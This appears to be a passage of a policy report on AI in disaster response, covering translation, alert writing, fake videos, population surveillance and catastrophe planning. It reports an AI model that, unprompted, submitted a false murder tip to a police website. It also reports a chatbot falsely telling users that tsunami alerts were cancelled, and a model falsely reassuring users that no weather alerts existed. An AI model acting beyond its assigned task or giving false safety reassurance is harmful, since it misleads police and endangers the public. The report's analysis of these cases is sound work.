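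AI can also help scarce specialists do more work. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists stayed in charge, but AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. An agency could use similar time savings to train junior staff or visit damaged towns, though a finance ministry might prefer to cut posts.

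Giving people a language model may not be enough. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians apparently did not know when to take its advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but better models alone do not solve this problem.

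Evidence from government offices is more limited. In a 2024 British trial, about 20,000 civil servants with Microsoft's Copilot assistant estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the business department found no firm evidence of higher productivity.

Language models could preserve some of what departing staff know. A new FEMA official could ask one how the agency housed people after an earlier hurricane and get an answer with links to the original memos. But a model can only draw on what people wrote down, so an agency would need to interview its 58 departing executives before they left. Models could also help a small office question contractors, for example by recalculating a bidder's claimed accuracy with a realistic base rate or finding the clause that makes a contract expensive to leave. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who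 use models this way get better contracts.

### Keeping skills alive

After the Polish study, experts called for training, performance monitoring and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. American aviation regulators had already advised airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A flood office could have its forecasters write down their own estimate before they see the model's. This would keep them in practice, show where they and the model disagree, and make it harder to accept the model's answer without thinking.

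Monitoring is difficult for a small office. The number of unaided cases needed in each period to detect a fall in success from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a fall from 28 to 22 per cent, *n* is about 810. A county that handles three floods a year will never have that many, so offices would have to pool results from shared exercises.

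The Turkish experiment suggests training beginners with tools that give hints and saving full answers for real emergencies. Managers could also require trainees to handle a set number of cases unaided before they get the tool.

In-house teams help an agency judge what it buys. The Czech hydrologists could test Google's flood model because they had local models and records to compare it with. Hallett's call for trained procurement officials rests on the same idea. A specialist is expensive for one small office, but twenty counties could share a $150,000-a-year engineer for $7,500 each. The engineer could test products before the counties buy them and run the drills in which staff work without them.

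## How does AI affect the information that officials and the public rely on?

Even a well-staffed agency depends on what people tell it, and people have to believe what it tells them. AI can sort thousands of incoming messages and translate a warning in minutes. It can also produce false reports, fake footage and summaries that leave out crucial information. Fake disaster videos have reached millions of people, but there is very little evidence that they have changed a rescue or an evacuation. Researchers have better measurements of ordinary errors, such as mistranslated instructions.

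### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and nobody had intended to deceive the police. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

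The police learned of the tip, and that an AI model had sent it, only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after it was sent. They called the delay unacceptable. The tip did no known harm to an investigation, but the spam filter was the only protection against it.

Emergency agencies use similar forms for damage reports and requests for help. If 1,000 people asked a county for rescue in one day and software added 10,000 false requests, the false requests would outnumber the real ones ten to one.

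| Filter | False requests let through | Genuine requests let through | Genuine requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Blocks 90% of false and 5% of genuine requests | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Blocks 99% of false and 20% of genuine requests | 100 | 800 | 200 |

With the moderate filter, more than half of the requests on the crews' list are false. The strict filter leaves few false requests on the list, but it also leaves 200 people without help. Operators could call back to check doubtful requests, as long as the phones work. No disaster agency seems to have reported false requests on this scale, although fraudsters already send forged relief claims in bulk.

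### Sorting and translating what people report

Software can also help officials find useful messages. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes CrisisSense-LLM, a language model that labels each social media post by type of event, by whether it is informative and by the kind of humanitarian need. Its developers tested it on posts from past disasters that people had already labelled, and nobody has used it during a live disaster. The model also doesn't check whether posts are true, so a convincing fake plea from a rooftop would belong in the same category as a real one.

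A 911 centre in Ohio already uses machine translation to let people text in their own language, and its software supplier advertises support for 55 languages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to the centre with an Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker, who both had trouble with the system. It expects Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognises Nepali only in the Devanagari script, whereas most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

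The dispatcher usually can't read the original message, and the sender never sees the translation or learns that a machine produced it, so neither can catch a mistake. The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data. These findings come from one visit, and Court and colleagues report no case of harm. The city still provides human interpreters for voice calls, who handled about 4,000 of 670,000 calls in 2024. Residents who hear that the text service covers 55 languages may text when they could have called and spoken through a human interpreter.

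### What a summary leaves out

Ministers rarely read field reports and rely on summaries instead. Suppose nineteen reports say that a levee is sound and one engineer reports water seeping through it. "The levee is largely holding" would be a fair summary of the twenty reports, but a dangerous one because it omits the seepage. If county, state and national offices each summarise what they receive from the level below, and each keeps a lone warning 80 per cent of the time, the warning reaches the top only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³).

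Language models also tend to drop qualifications. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared summaries of scientific papers and found that those written by language models had nearly five times higher odds of containing an overly broad generalisation than summaries written by people. The models they tested are now old. People make the same mistake. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" something that was only a model's estimate.

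Missing data in an AI system's answer can be harder to notice than a missing caveat. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, a language model without access to official alerts gave the false answer that there were none. The incident prompted Fadurudeen's *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), which tested versions of an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by replaying 69 cases with a real US weather alert and 32 without one.

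| What the model received | Implied calm during a real alert | Gave some level of alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's own instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0% | 88% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 38% | 97% |
| No alerts, and an instruction to admit this | 45% | 100% |

Giving the model access to the alerts removed the false reassurance. Telling it to admit its blind spot did not help; it did so in only 12 of 69 answers, and the rise from 38 to 45 per cent could easily be chance. Connecting a model to good data is not enough, however, because the version in the second row raised alarms on most quiet days.

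The study is small, and Fadurudeen built the assistant and labelled all the answers alone. He also wrote the final categories after a first pass, which lowered the best version's rate from 9 per cent to zero. The computer that recorded the alerts was in sleep mode 77 per cent of the time, so the data include few short-lived dangers such as tornadoes. Anyone who runs such a system should also worry that an automatic text search caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances, and that the first version of the dataset contained ten tsunami warnings that were actually tests. A similar error in 1979 made NORAD's screens falsely show a mass Soviet attack.

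An operations centre could have the same problem if the feed from one county fails. An AI summary of the other feeds may show no emergency, even if there is one in that county.

### Are AI-written warnings any better?

Human-written alerts are a low standard for AI to meet. A complete alert includes its source, the hazard, the place, the time and instructions on what to do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5 per cent of the alerts that American authorities sent to mobile phones from 2012 to 2022 included all five. Alerts of up to 360 characters were more often complete than those written to the old limit of 90.

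Sutton, one of the researchers, later told Congress that training was part of the problem (*Effective Alerts and Warnings*, 2025). Only one person in each alerting authority has to take a two-hour online course, and the monthly proficiency test checks whether staff can operate the software, so a message reading "Test, Test, Test" passes. Jargon also confuses the public, as many people can't tell an evacuation warning (get ready) from an evacuation order (leave now).

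A language model can easily write a complete alert in plain words, but the facts in it may be wrong. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that the graphic was inaccurate. Most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably already widespread. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule that allows AI drafts if a meteorologist checks them, because people hiding their use of AI won't ask a colleague to check the result.

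Writing alerts from a standard template is a simpler alternative to using AI. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people understood and believed template alerts more than ordinary ones, even complete ones, and felt more able to act. AI-written alerts therefore need to be better than those from a good template, which is a much higher standard than current practice. A model could also fill in the template, with ordinary software checking that no element is missing.

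Whether people trust such messages seems to depend on who they think wrote them. In a study at the University of Texas at Austin, people often found AI-generated emergency messages more credible than human-written ones (Texas Connect, 2025). In a University of Kansas experiment, however, students found a company's statement about a tainted product more credible and effective when they believed a person had written it than when they believed AI had, according to the university's *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*. The wording was identical, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, so the label alone made the difference. The Austin result may partly reflect better writing.

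In tests of hurricane chatbots built on GPT-4, people rated a formal or culturally tailored tone as more credible and an informal one as friendlier (University of Florida's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Can Help Diverse Communities Prepare for Florida Hurricanes*). All of this evidence comes from people rating messages, so it does not show whether anyone would leave home in response to an AI-written alert. Reading a corporate apology is also very different from deciding whether to evacuate with your family.

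### Ten minutes instead of an hour

The US National Weather Service has used AI to translate its warnings. With it, the service's Spanish-speaking forecasters cut the time to translate a hurricane bulletin from an hour to less than ten minutes, including some human checking, according to *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym, 2026). The service paused its translations in April 2025 because a contract had lapsed, and resumed them later that month.

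Ayvazyan and colleagues tested how well people understood unchecked AI translations of safety advice. They had ChatGPT translate an Australian government text on surviving an earthquake, then asked more than 100 language students in Melbourne and Tarragona how they understood the instructions. Chinese speakers misread "drop to the ground" in about half of their answers, often as a position that would be dangerous in an earthquake. The Spanish translation said "door" instead of "doorway", so only 44 per cent of Spanish speakers understood that they should not shelter in a doorway.

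These rates overstate the problem because the researchers had shortened the text to concentrate the passages that looked wrong. They also used a model from October 2024, and by April 2025 it no longer made some of the errors. Asking ChatGPT to list the features of good warnings and then revise its own work fixed the doorway error in Spanish but not the "drop" error in Chinese. The revised Chinese sentence about doorways was still ambiguous, yet 44 per cent of the Chinese speakers preferred it to their own revision, so fluent wording can hide errors even from people who are training to find them.

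AI translations that people have checked clearly help a state that would otherwise send its warnings in only one language. Earthquake instructions rarely change, so an agency can have people correct the translations years before anyone needs them.

### Fake waves and false cancellations

On 29 July 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia, phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts. AI-generated videos of giant waves appeared within minutes, and many gained millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers responded (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled. That error was probably more dangerous than the videos, because it could send people back to the beach, while a fake video might make them flee unnecessarily.

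Fake footage also circulated during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and the Los Angeles fires and Texas floods of 2025. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, AI videos spread so widely that the government urged people to rely on official sources. Beaty reports that the fakes circulating during the May 2025 standoff between India and Pakistan included an audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert.

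All of this evidence is about how widely the fakes circulated, and some of those views may have lasted two seconds and left the viewer unconvinced. There seems to be no published count of people who stayed, fled or sent rescuers to the wrong place because of an AI fake, and no sign that either government believed the audio clip.

Corrections arrive too late to reach most viewers. Beaty cites research in which half of the engagement with a typical viral post came within two hours. If half of the remaining engagement comes in every two hours after that, a label that appears after six hours misses seven-eighths of the total.

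People who know that fakes are common may also dismiss real footage or a real warning, an effect that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. This could do more harm than the fakes, because people who ignore a real evacuation order can die even if no fake video ever fooled them. However, nobody seems to have measured the effect in a disaster yet.

### Distrust that did not need AI

After the Maui wildfires of 2023, thousands of people shared claims that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Accounts linked to China spread a similar story about a "weather weapon". Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that others claimed FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which revived memories of colonisation among Indigenous residents. This rumour could have kept people from claiming help they needed.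 It was persuasive because of Hawaii's history, and a plain text post was enough to spread it.

The clearest effect on relief work also came from rumour and hostility together. In October 2024, FEMA interrupted door-to-door visits in parts of North Carolina after threats against its staff, while false stories about its hurricane aid were spreading. Claims that COVID-19 vaccines caused infertility were common in 2021, before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The association between low trust and higher infection rates dates from the same period.

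AI may make such stories cheaper to produce and illustrate, but it did not create the audience for them. Using AI to check claims may also do little to persuade that audience. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. How credible they found the results depended mainly on the participants themselves, and those who already accepted the scientific consensus were more inclined to believe the results.

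### Signatures, labels and links

Agencies can digitally sign the files they publish. The agency's software calculates a short code from a file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can then use a public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed. The C2PA standard does this for images and also records whether a camera or an AI tool produced them. Beaty wants agencies to publish images signed this way and platforms to display the credentials prominently, which few do.

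A signature is good evidence of an image's origin but not of its accuracy. The Alabama graphic came from a genuine county official and would have passed a signature check. While few people use signatures, the lack of one is very weak evidence that an image is fake. If half the images of a flood are genuine and a tenth of those are signed, an unsigned image still has a 47 per cent chance of being genuine (0.45/0.95). A rescue service can't ignore unsigned images, because most people trapped by a flood will send ordinary photos.

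Following up a warning is cheaper and has experimental support. *Are We Safe Yet?* (Walpole, Sutton and Olson, 2025) found that people who received another message after an alert, such as one saying the danger had passed, rated the agency as more credible and transparent than people who heard nothing more. If a chatbot wrongly said that a warning had been cancelled, people could also check whether the agency had sent an all-clear.

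Officials could require every statement in an AI-written summary to link to the report behind it. This makes invented statements easier to catch, but checking takes time. If 2 of 40 statements are wrong, a duty officer who checks 10 has only a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors, so it makes sense to start with the statements somebody is about to act on. Links also don't show what the summary left out. To protect the engineer at the levee, the software would have to list the reports the summary did not use, with any that contradict it at the top. Ordinary code should display a notice whenever a data feed stops, because a model might not follow an instruction to do so.

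## What happens when AI lets a state see its population in more detail?

Governments can collect data on whole populations from phone records, satellite images and compulsory apps instead of waiting for people to send in reports. They can then use machine learning to estimate who is poor, ill or dangerous. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these methods helped Togo find poor people when it had no list of them. But officials in a Chinese city used a health app to restrict the movements of people who wanted their savings back from troubled banks.

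### Scott's argument about legibility

Legibility is the political scientist James C. Scott's term for the degree to which a state can see, count and classify its people and territory. Scott developed the idea in his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) and summarised it in a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above*. Early states knew very little about who their subjects were, what they owned or how much they harvested. To tax and conscript them, officials imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, which recorded only what the state needed.

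One of Scott's examples is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials valued a forest by the timber revenue it could yield each year. They measured sample plots, sorted the trees into five sizes and calculated how much wood they could cut. Their figures left out the fodder, medicines and kindling that villagers collected, as well as nearly all the other plants and animals. Foresters then planted new forests to suit the calculations, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. For nearly a century these forests produced steady yields at low cost. Then growth declined steeply because the trees had used up the soil that the old forest had built. The uniform forests were also more vulnerable to disease and storms.

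Scott accepts that legibility can save lives. Several towns in Connecticut have a road that residents call the Durham Road, so an ambulance driver needs the state's name, Route 77, to find the right one. In a reply to the essay, the economist Brad DeLong argued that states cannot protect people they cannot see.

According to Scott, the worst disasters happen when legibility is combined with three other conditions: "high modernism" (great confidence that experts can redesign society by rational planning), an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects that authoritarianism is the real cause, and compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on brush, drought, wind and an arsonist. The objection is fair, but legibility still carries a risk, because an authoritarian government that takes power would inherit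 any register a democratic one had built.

### Does machine learning repeat the fault?

Machine learning may avoid part of the problem because it can use far more local detail than a clerk with a form. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade argue that machine learning discards much less information than traditional bureaucracy and can sort people into narrower categories that change as new data arrive. For example, a relief agency could assess each household separately instead of treating a whole district as poor.

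Farrell and Fourcade also argue that people find these categories harder to see and contest. Anyone could look at a map and see that American lenders were refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods. A borrower whose credit score depends partly on her phone's average battery level may never learn this, and cannot easily join others in the same position to complain.

Scott placed great value on the practical knowledge people gain from long experience, such as a farmer's feel for the local soil, and thought that formal rules could not capture it. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell writes that it is an open question whether machine learning can capture some of this knowledge. In *AI as Social Technology*, he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out a more definite weakness of machine learning. Developers train models to do well on average, which makes them worse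 at handling rare situations and small groups, and a model may give no sign that a case is beyond its ability. This matters a good deal for catastrophes because they are rare.

More detail also doesn't help if the records are false. Farrell and Shalizi cite the famine in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. A language model that summarised the provinces' reports would have repeated their figures. Satellite images of the fields might have exposed the exaggeration, because local officials could not have altered them so easily. So AI is most likely to correct a government's view when it uses evidence that neither the people being judged nor the officials reporting on them control.

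### Finding poor households in Togo

Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme, Novissi, in April 2020. It had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. At first it paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter roll. It then wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from GiveDirectly and a team of researchers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how they did it.

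Togo's government chose the country's 100 poorest cantons, the smallest of its administrative areas, from a total of 397. It used estimates of wealth for every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square of the country, which a machine-learning model had produced from satellite images. Researchers then surveyed thousands of mobile phone users about their living conditions, trained a second model to predict poverty from phone-use records, and applied it to the other subscribers. People registered by phone, and those the model estimated were poor enough received payments by phone.

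The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people in the eligible areas. The table shows what share of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed, both in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
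| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, Togo's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Well-calibrated household register, which Togo lacked | no data | 37% |

Machine learning was the best method available for the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. Many of those it wrongly chose were probably poor too, since more than half of Togo's population lives below the international poverty line. In the national simulation, paying agricultural workers did slightly better than machine learning, and a good register would have done much better. The rural figures are also less certain than they look, because the phone survey could not measure what households consumed. The researchers instead judged poverty by an estimate that captures only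 about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

The model was one of several obstacles. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of attempts succeeded, after an average of four tries. If these steps were independent of the model's errors, only about 14 per cent of the poorest registered voters would have tried to register, succeeded and been selected by the model (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). The true figure could be higher if the same people failed at several steps, or lower because 27 per cent of registrations matched no recent phone records.

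People without phones could not receive anything. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 71 per cent of rural men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of rural women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. A government's algorithm could therefore pass a fairness test even when many more women than men cannot join the programme.

The model and the phone data also need to be kept up to date. When either was about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which cancelled most of the advantage over choosing by area. Togo could use the method because it could run a new survey during a pandemic. If Togo used the method repeatedly, people might also learn to change how they used their phones, much as French peasants built houses with fewer windows when the state taxed windows.

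### Red codes in Henan

Phone records that help a government find poor people can also show where its critics live and whom they call. During the pandemic, China gave each resident a coloured health code on a phone app. A green code let people into public places, while a red one meant quarantine. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, customers who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red.

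The city's investigators found that two officials had ordered the red health codes and three other people had carried out the order, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. The codes were given to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside the province. One woman told a reporter that four members of her family had also received red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. The codes turned green again after the national media covered the story.

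The authorities dismissed the senior official, demoted his deputy and gave the other three demerits. The investigators did not explain in their announcement how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that legal liability remained unresolved. A month after the punishments, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

This abuse required only a list of names and access to the system, not machine learning. The app made it easy, because officials could restrict more than a thousand people without sending police to their homes.

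### Police access in Singapore

Singapore's government broke its promise to use contact-tracing data only to contain the virus. It made the promise when it introduced its contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told Parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). The next day, another minister said the police had obtained TraceTogether data once, in a murder case (Malay Mail, 2021).

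The government's digital ministry (MDDI) admitted the error within days in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). In February the government passed a law that confirmed police access but limited it to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, kidnapping and terrorism. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The law was stricter than the previous rules, which let police use the data for any crime, but looser than the original promise.

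By then more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or an equivalent token, so the government did not need to persuade many more people to join. If a country revealed such access earlier, people might refuse to take part. The next pandemic will be a better test of people's willingness to join, since Singapore's residents now know that ministers can change the terms.

### Could surveillance prevent a catastrophe?

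In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether some dangers might justify far more surveillance than any of this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's history, anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban the research, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Before long, extortionists, nihilists and merely curious people would destroy many cities.

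The argument for surveillance has four premises: as technology advances, some discovery will eventually make mass destruction easy; nobody will be able to un-invent it; a few people in any large population would use it, even at great cost to themselves; and police today cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop them. If all this is true, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments can detect and stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

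Such policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose that 80 of the world's 8 billion people try to use the weapon, and police stop each attempt independently with probability *q*. Then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − *q*⁸⁰

If police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 80 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55 per cent. If they have a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one, it falls to 0.8 per cent.

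Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists, though he does not claim that one does. He also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. These restrict freedom much less, but they work only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments can foresee more dangers.

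One reply to Bostrom is that real threats are so rare that even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people, as Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). If there were 80 attackers worldwide, a system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 80 million innocent people, or a million for each attacker. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce that number but let more attackers through. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this trade-off, partly because people change their behaviour to avoid detection. Their argument is strong against attempts to predict who is dangerous from ordinary behaviour, but weaker against a system that looks for a distinctive physical act, such as assembling a particular device.

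Another reply is that governments would abuse the system. Henan's officials misused a much simpler one within a few weeks of the bank closures. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* reports that China has combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population in Xinjiang. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may produce people who want to destroy civilisation. If it doubled the number of attackers to 160, police with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one would face an 80 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. This idea is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

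The most serious objection is probably that a bad regime might never lose power, because a government that can stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop any small group from organising an opposition. Political scientists disagree about how much AI helps such regimes. Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression hide what they think, which leaves less useful information in the data for training AI. Farrell discusses this argument in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) and notes that some autocrats run secret opinion polls for the same reason. By contrast, MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes research which found that China's use of facial recognition against unrest and its development of AI reinforce each other.

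Both findings may be right. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that AI is much better at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects than at finding unknown threats among millions of people. If so, surveillance could track known opponents well enough to keep a regime in power long before it could reliably stop the lone attacker in Bostrom's argument.

### Why emergency powers last, and what might limit them

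The officials who hold an emergency power often decide when the emergency is over. An official who gives up the power too early may take the blame if the danger returns, while few people notice if she keeps it a year too long. Once a system exists, putting it to a new use also takes little extra work. Singapore's police, for example, did not have to build anything to obtain the tracing data.

An expiry date helps because the power lapses unless the legislature votes to renew it, but Singapore's law let a minister choose the date. In February 2023 the government told people they could uninstall the app and said it had already deleted all identifiable data except data from the murder case, Mothership (2023) reported. The system did not formally end until January 2024, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Until then the government kept registration details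 so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous variant appeared. That was a reasonable precaution, but a government can nearly always find a reasonable argument for keeping a system like this. An expiry date would not have helped in Henan, where officials misused the health codes while the epidemic controls were still in force.

Purpose limits, which restrict what officials may use data for, are meant to prevent that kind of misuse. Henan already had rules on who could change a health code and why, but the officials broke them. The abuse came to light because depositors complained online and to journalists. Purpose limits therefore need somebody outside the office to check for breaches. An auditor in Henan could easily have found 1,317 codes with no medical basis by comparing red codes with test results and contact records.

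Audits also matter when a system closes. Singapore says it has deleted its tracing data, apart from the murder-case records, which the police will keep indefinitely. The public cannot verify most of this, and Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an audit of the deletion. Courts can also act as a check, but only if governments obey them. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Russian protester whom the Moscow metro's facial recognition had identified, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

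Abuses usually require several people to cooperate, and AI could remove that safeguard. In 2024, for example, South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The research organisation Forethought, which cites this case in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), worries that software will not refuse. In Henan, two officials needed three others to change the health codes, and any of the three could have objected or told a journalist. If an AI agent could have changed the codes, the two officials might not have needed anyone else.

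Forethought's proposals mostly concern the United States. Forethought wants the government to keep full logs of its AI use as official records, and wants software to report suspicious activity automatically to an oversight body such as a congressional committee. It would give the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit AI in national security and let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. It also supports "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law even when an official tells it not to. On surveillance, it suggests closing the loophole that lets agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers.

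Logging and automatic reports would probably have exposed the Henan abuse quickly if they went to someone the two officials did not control. Law-following AI is harder to judge. Such a system might easily refuse to give a red code to someone with no link to an infection, since the rule is clear. But it would have allowed Singapore's police to take the tracing data, because that was legal from the start. Forethought acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which laws such a system should follow and how it should recognise a violation, and that some of Forethought's rules could slow the government's use of AI. Such a slowdown could delay aid in an emergency, so a government would do better to set up the logs and choose the auditors beforehand.

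## Do lessons from floods and COVID-19 apply to a global catastrophe?

Most of what is known about AI in emergencies comes from events that happen often and leave most of the world able to help. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, forecasters and mapmakers in the United States kept working. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, but electricity, the internet and food supplies mostly held up. A global catastrophe could be harder to handle because it would be rare, it could disable the helpers as well, and somebody might have caused it on purpose.

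Lessons about organisation probably apply best to a global catastrophe, since a missing signature delays aid in any disaster. Measurements of how accurate AI tools were in past disasters apply much less well. Governments can also learn little from ordinary disasters about whether they would still have access to their AI tools, because such disasters rarely make every country need more computing power at once.

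### What past cases cannot teach

Machine learning needs examples, and nobody has records of an engineered pandemic or of a war in which two states both used nuclear weapons. History gives little guidance even on how likely such events are. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. If the yearly chance of one were a constant *p*, the chance of such a run would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹, which stays above 5 per cent for any *p* up to about 3.6 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from close to zero to about 1 in 28.

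Physical simulations can replace some of the missing examples, but their errors accumulate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the steps from the number of warheads through fires, smoke and cooling to the effects on society, and finds that each step adds uncertainty. Suppose there are five steps and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the final estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, but if they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 32.

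An AI model trained on these simulations would give answers faster but repeat the simulations' errors. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a UN scientific panel, notes that many studies of the climate after a nuclear war rely on the same modelling data. Several AI models trained on those studies could all give the same wrong answers.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in a rare event. Greece's Eva program and the COVID-19 forecasters could adjust to new results within days or weeks. A government that plants the wrong crops after a sudden cooling learns of its mistake only when the harvest fails. In a deliberate attack, the attacker can also study a detection system and choose a method it misses.

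### Who would get the computing power?

A flood increases one region's demand for AI services while demand elsewhere stays about the same. In a worldwide emergency, many governments would ask the same few companies for more at the same time, and someone would have to decide whose requests to meet first.

Suppliers made such decisions in March 2020, when demand for cloud services jumped. Microsoft announced that, if capacity ran short, priority for new capacity would go to first responders, health and emergency services, critical government systems and the basic functions that remote workers needed. It also favoured existing customers, which would have disadvantaged an agency that had not yet signed up. CIO Dive reported no significant disruption, although the success rate for new deployments in the busiest regions fell below 99.99 per cent.

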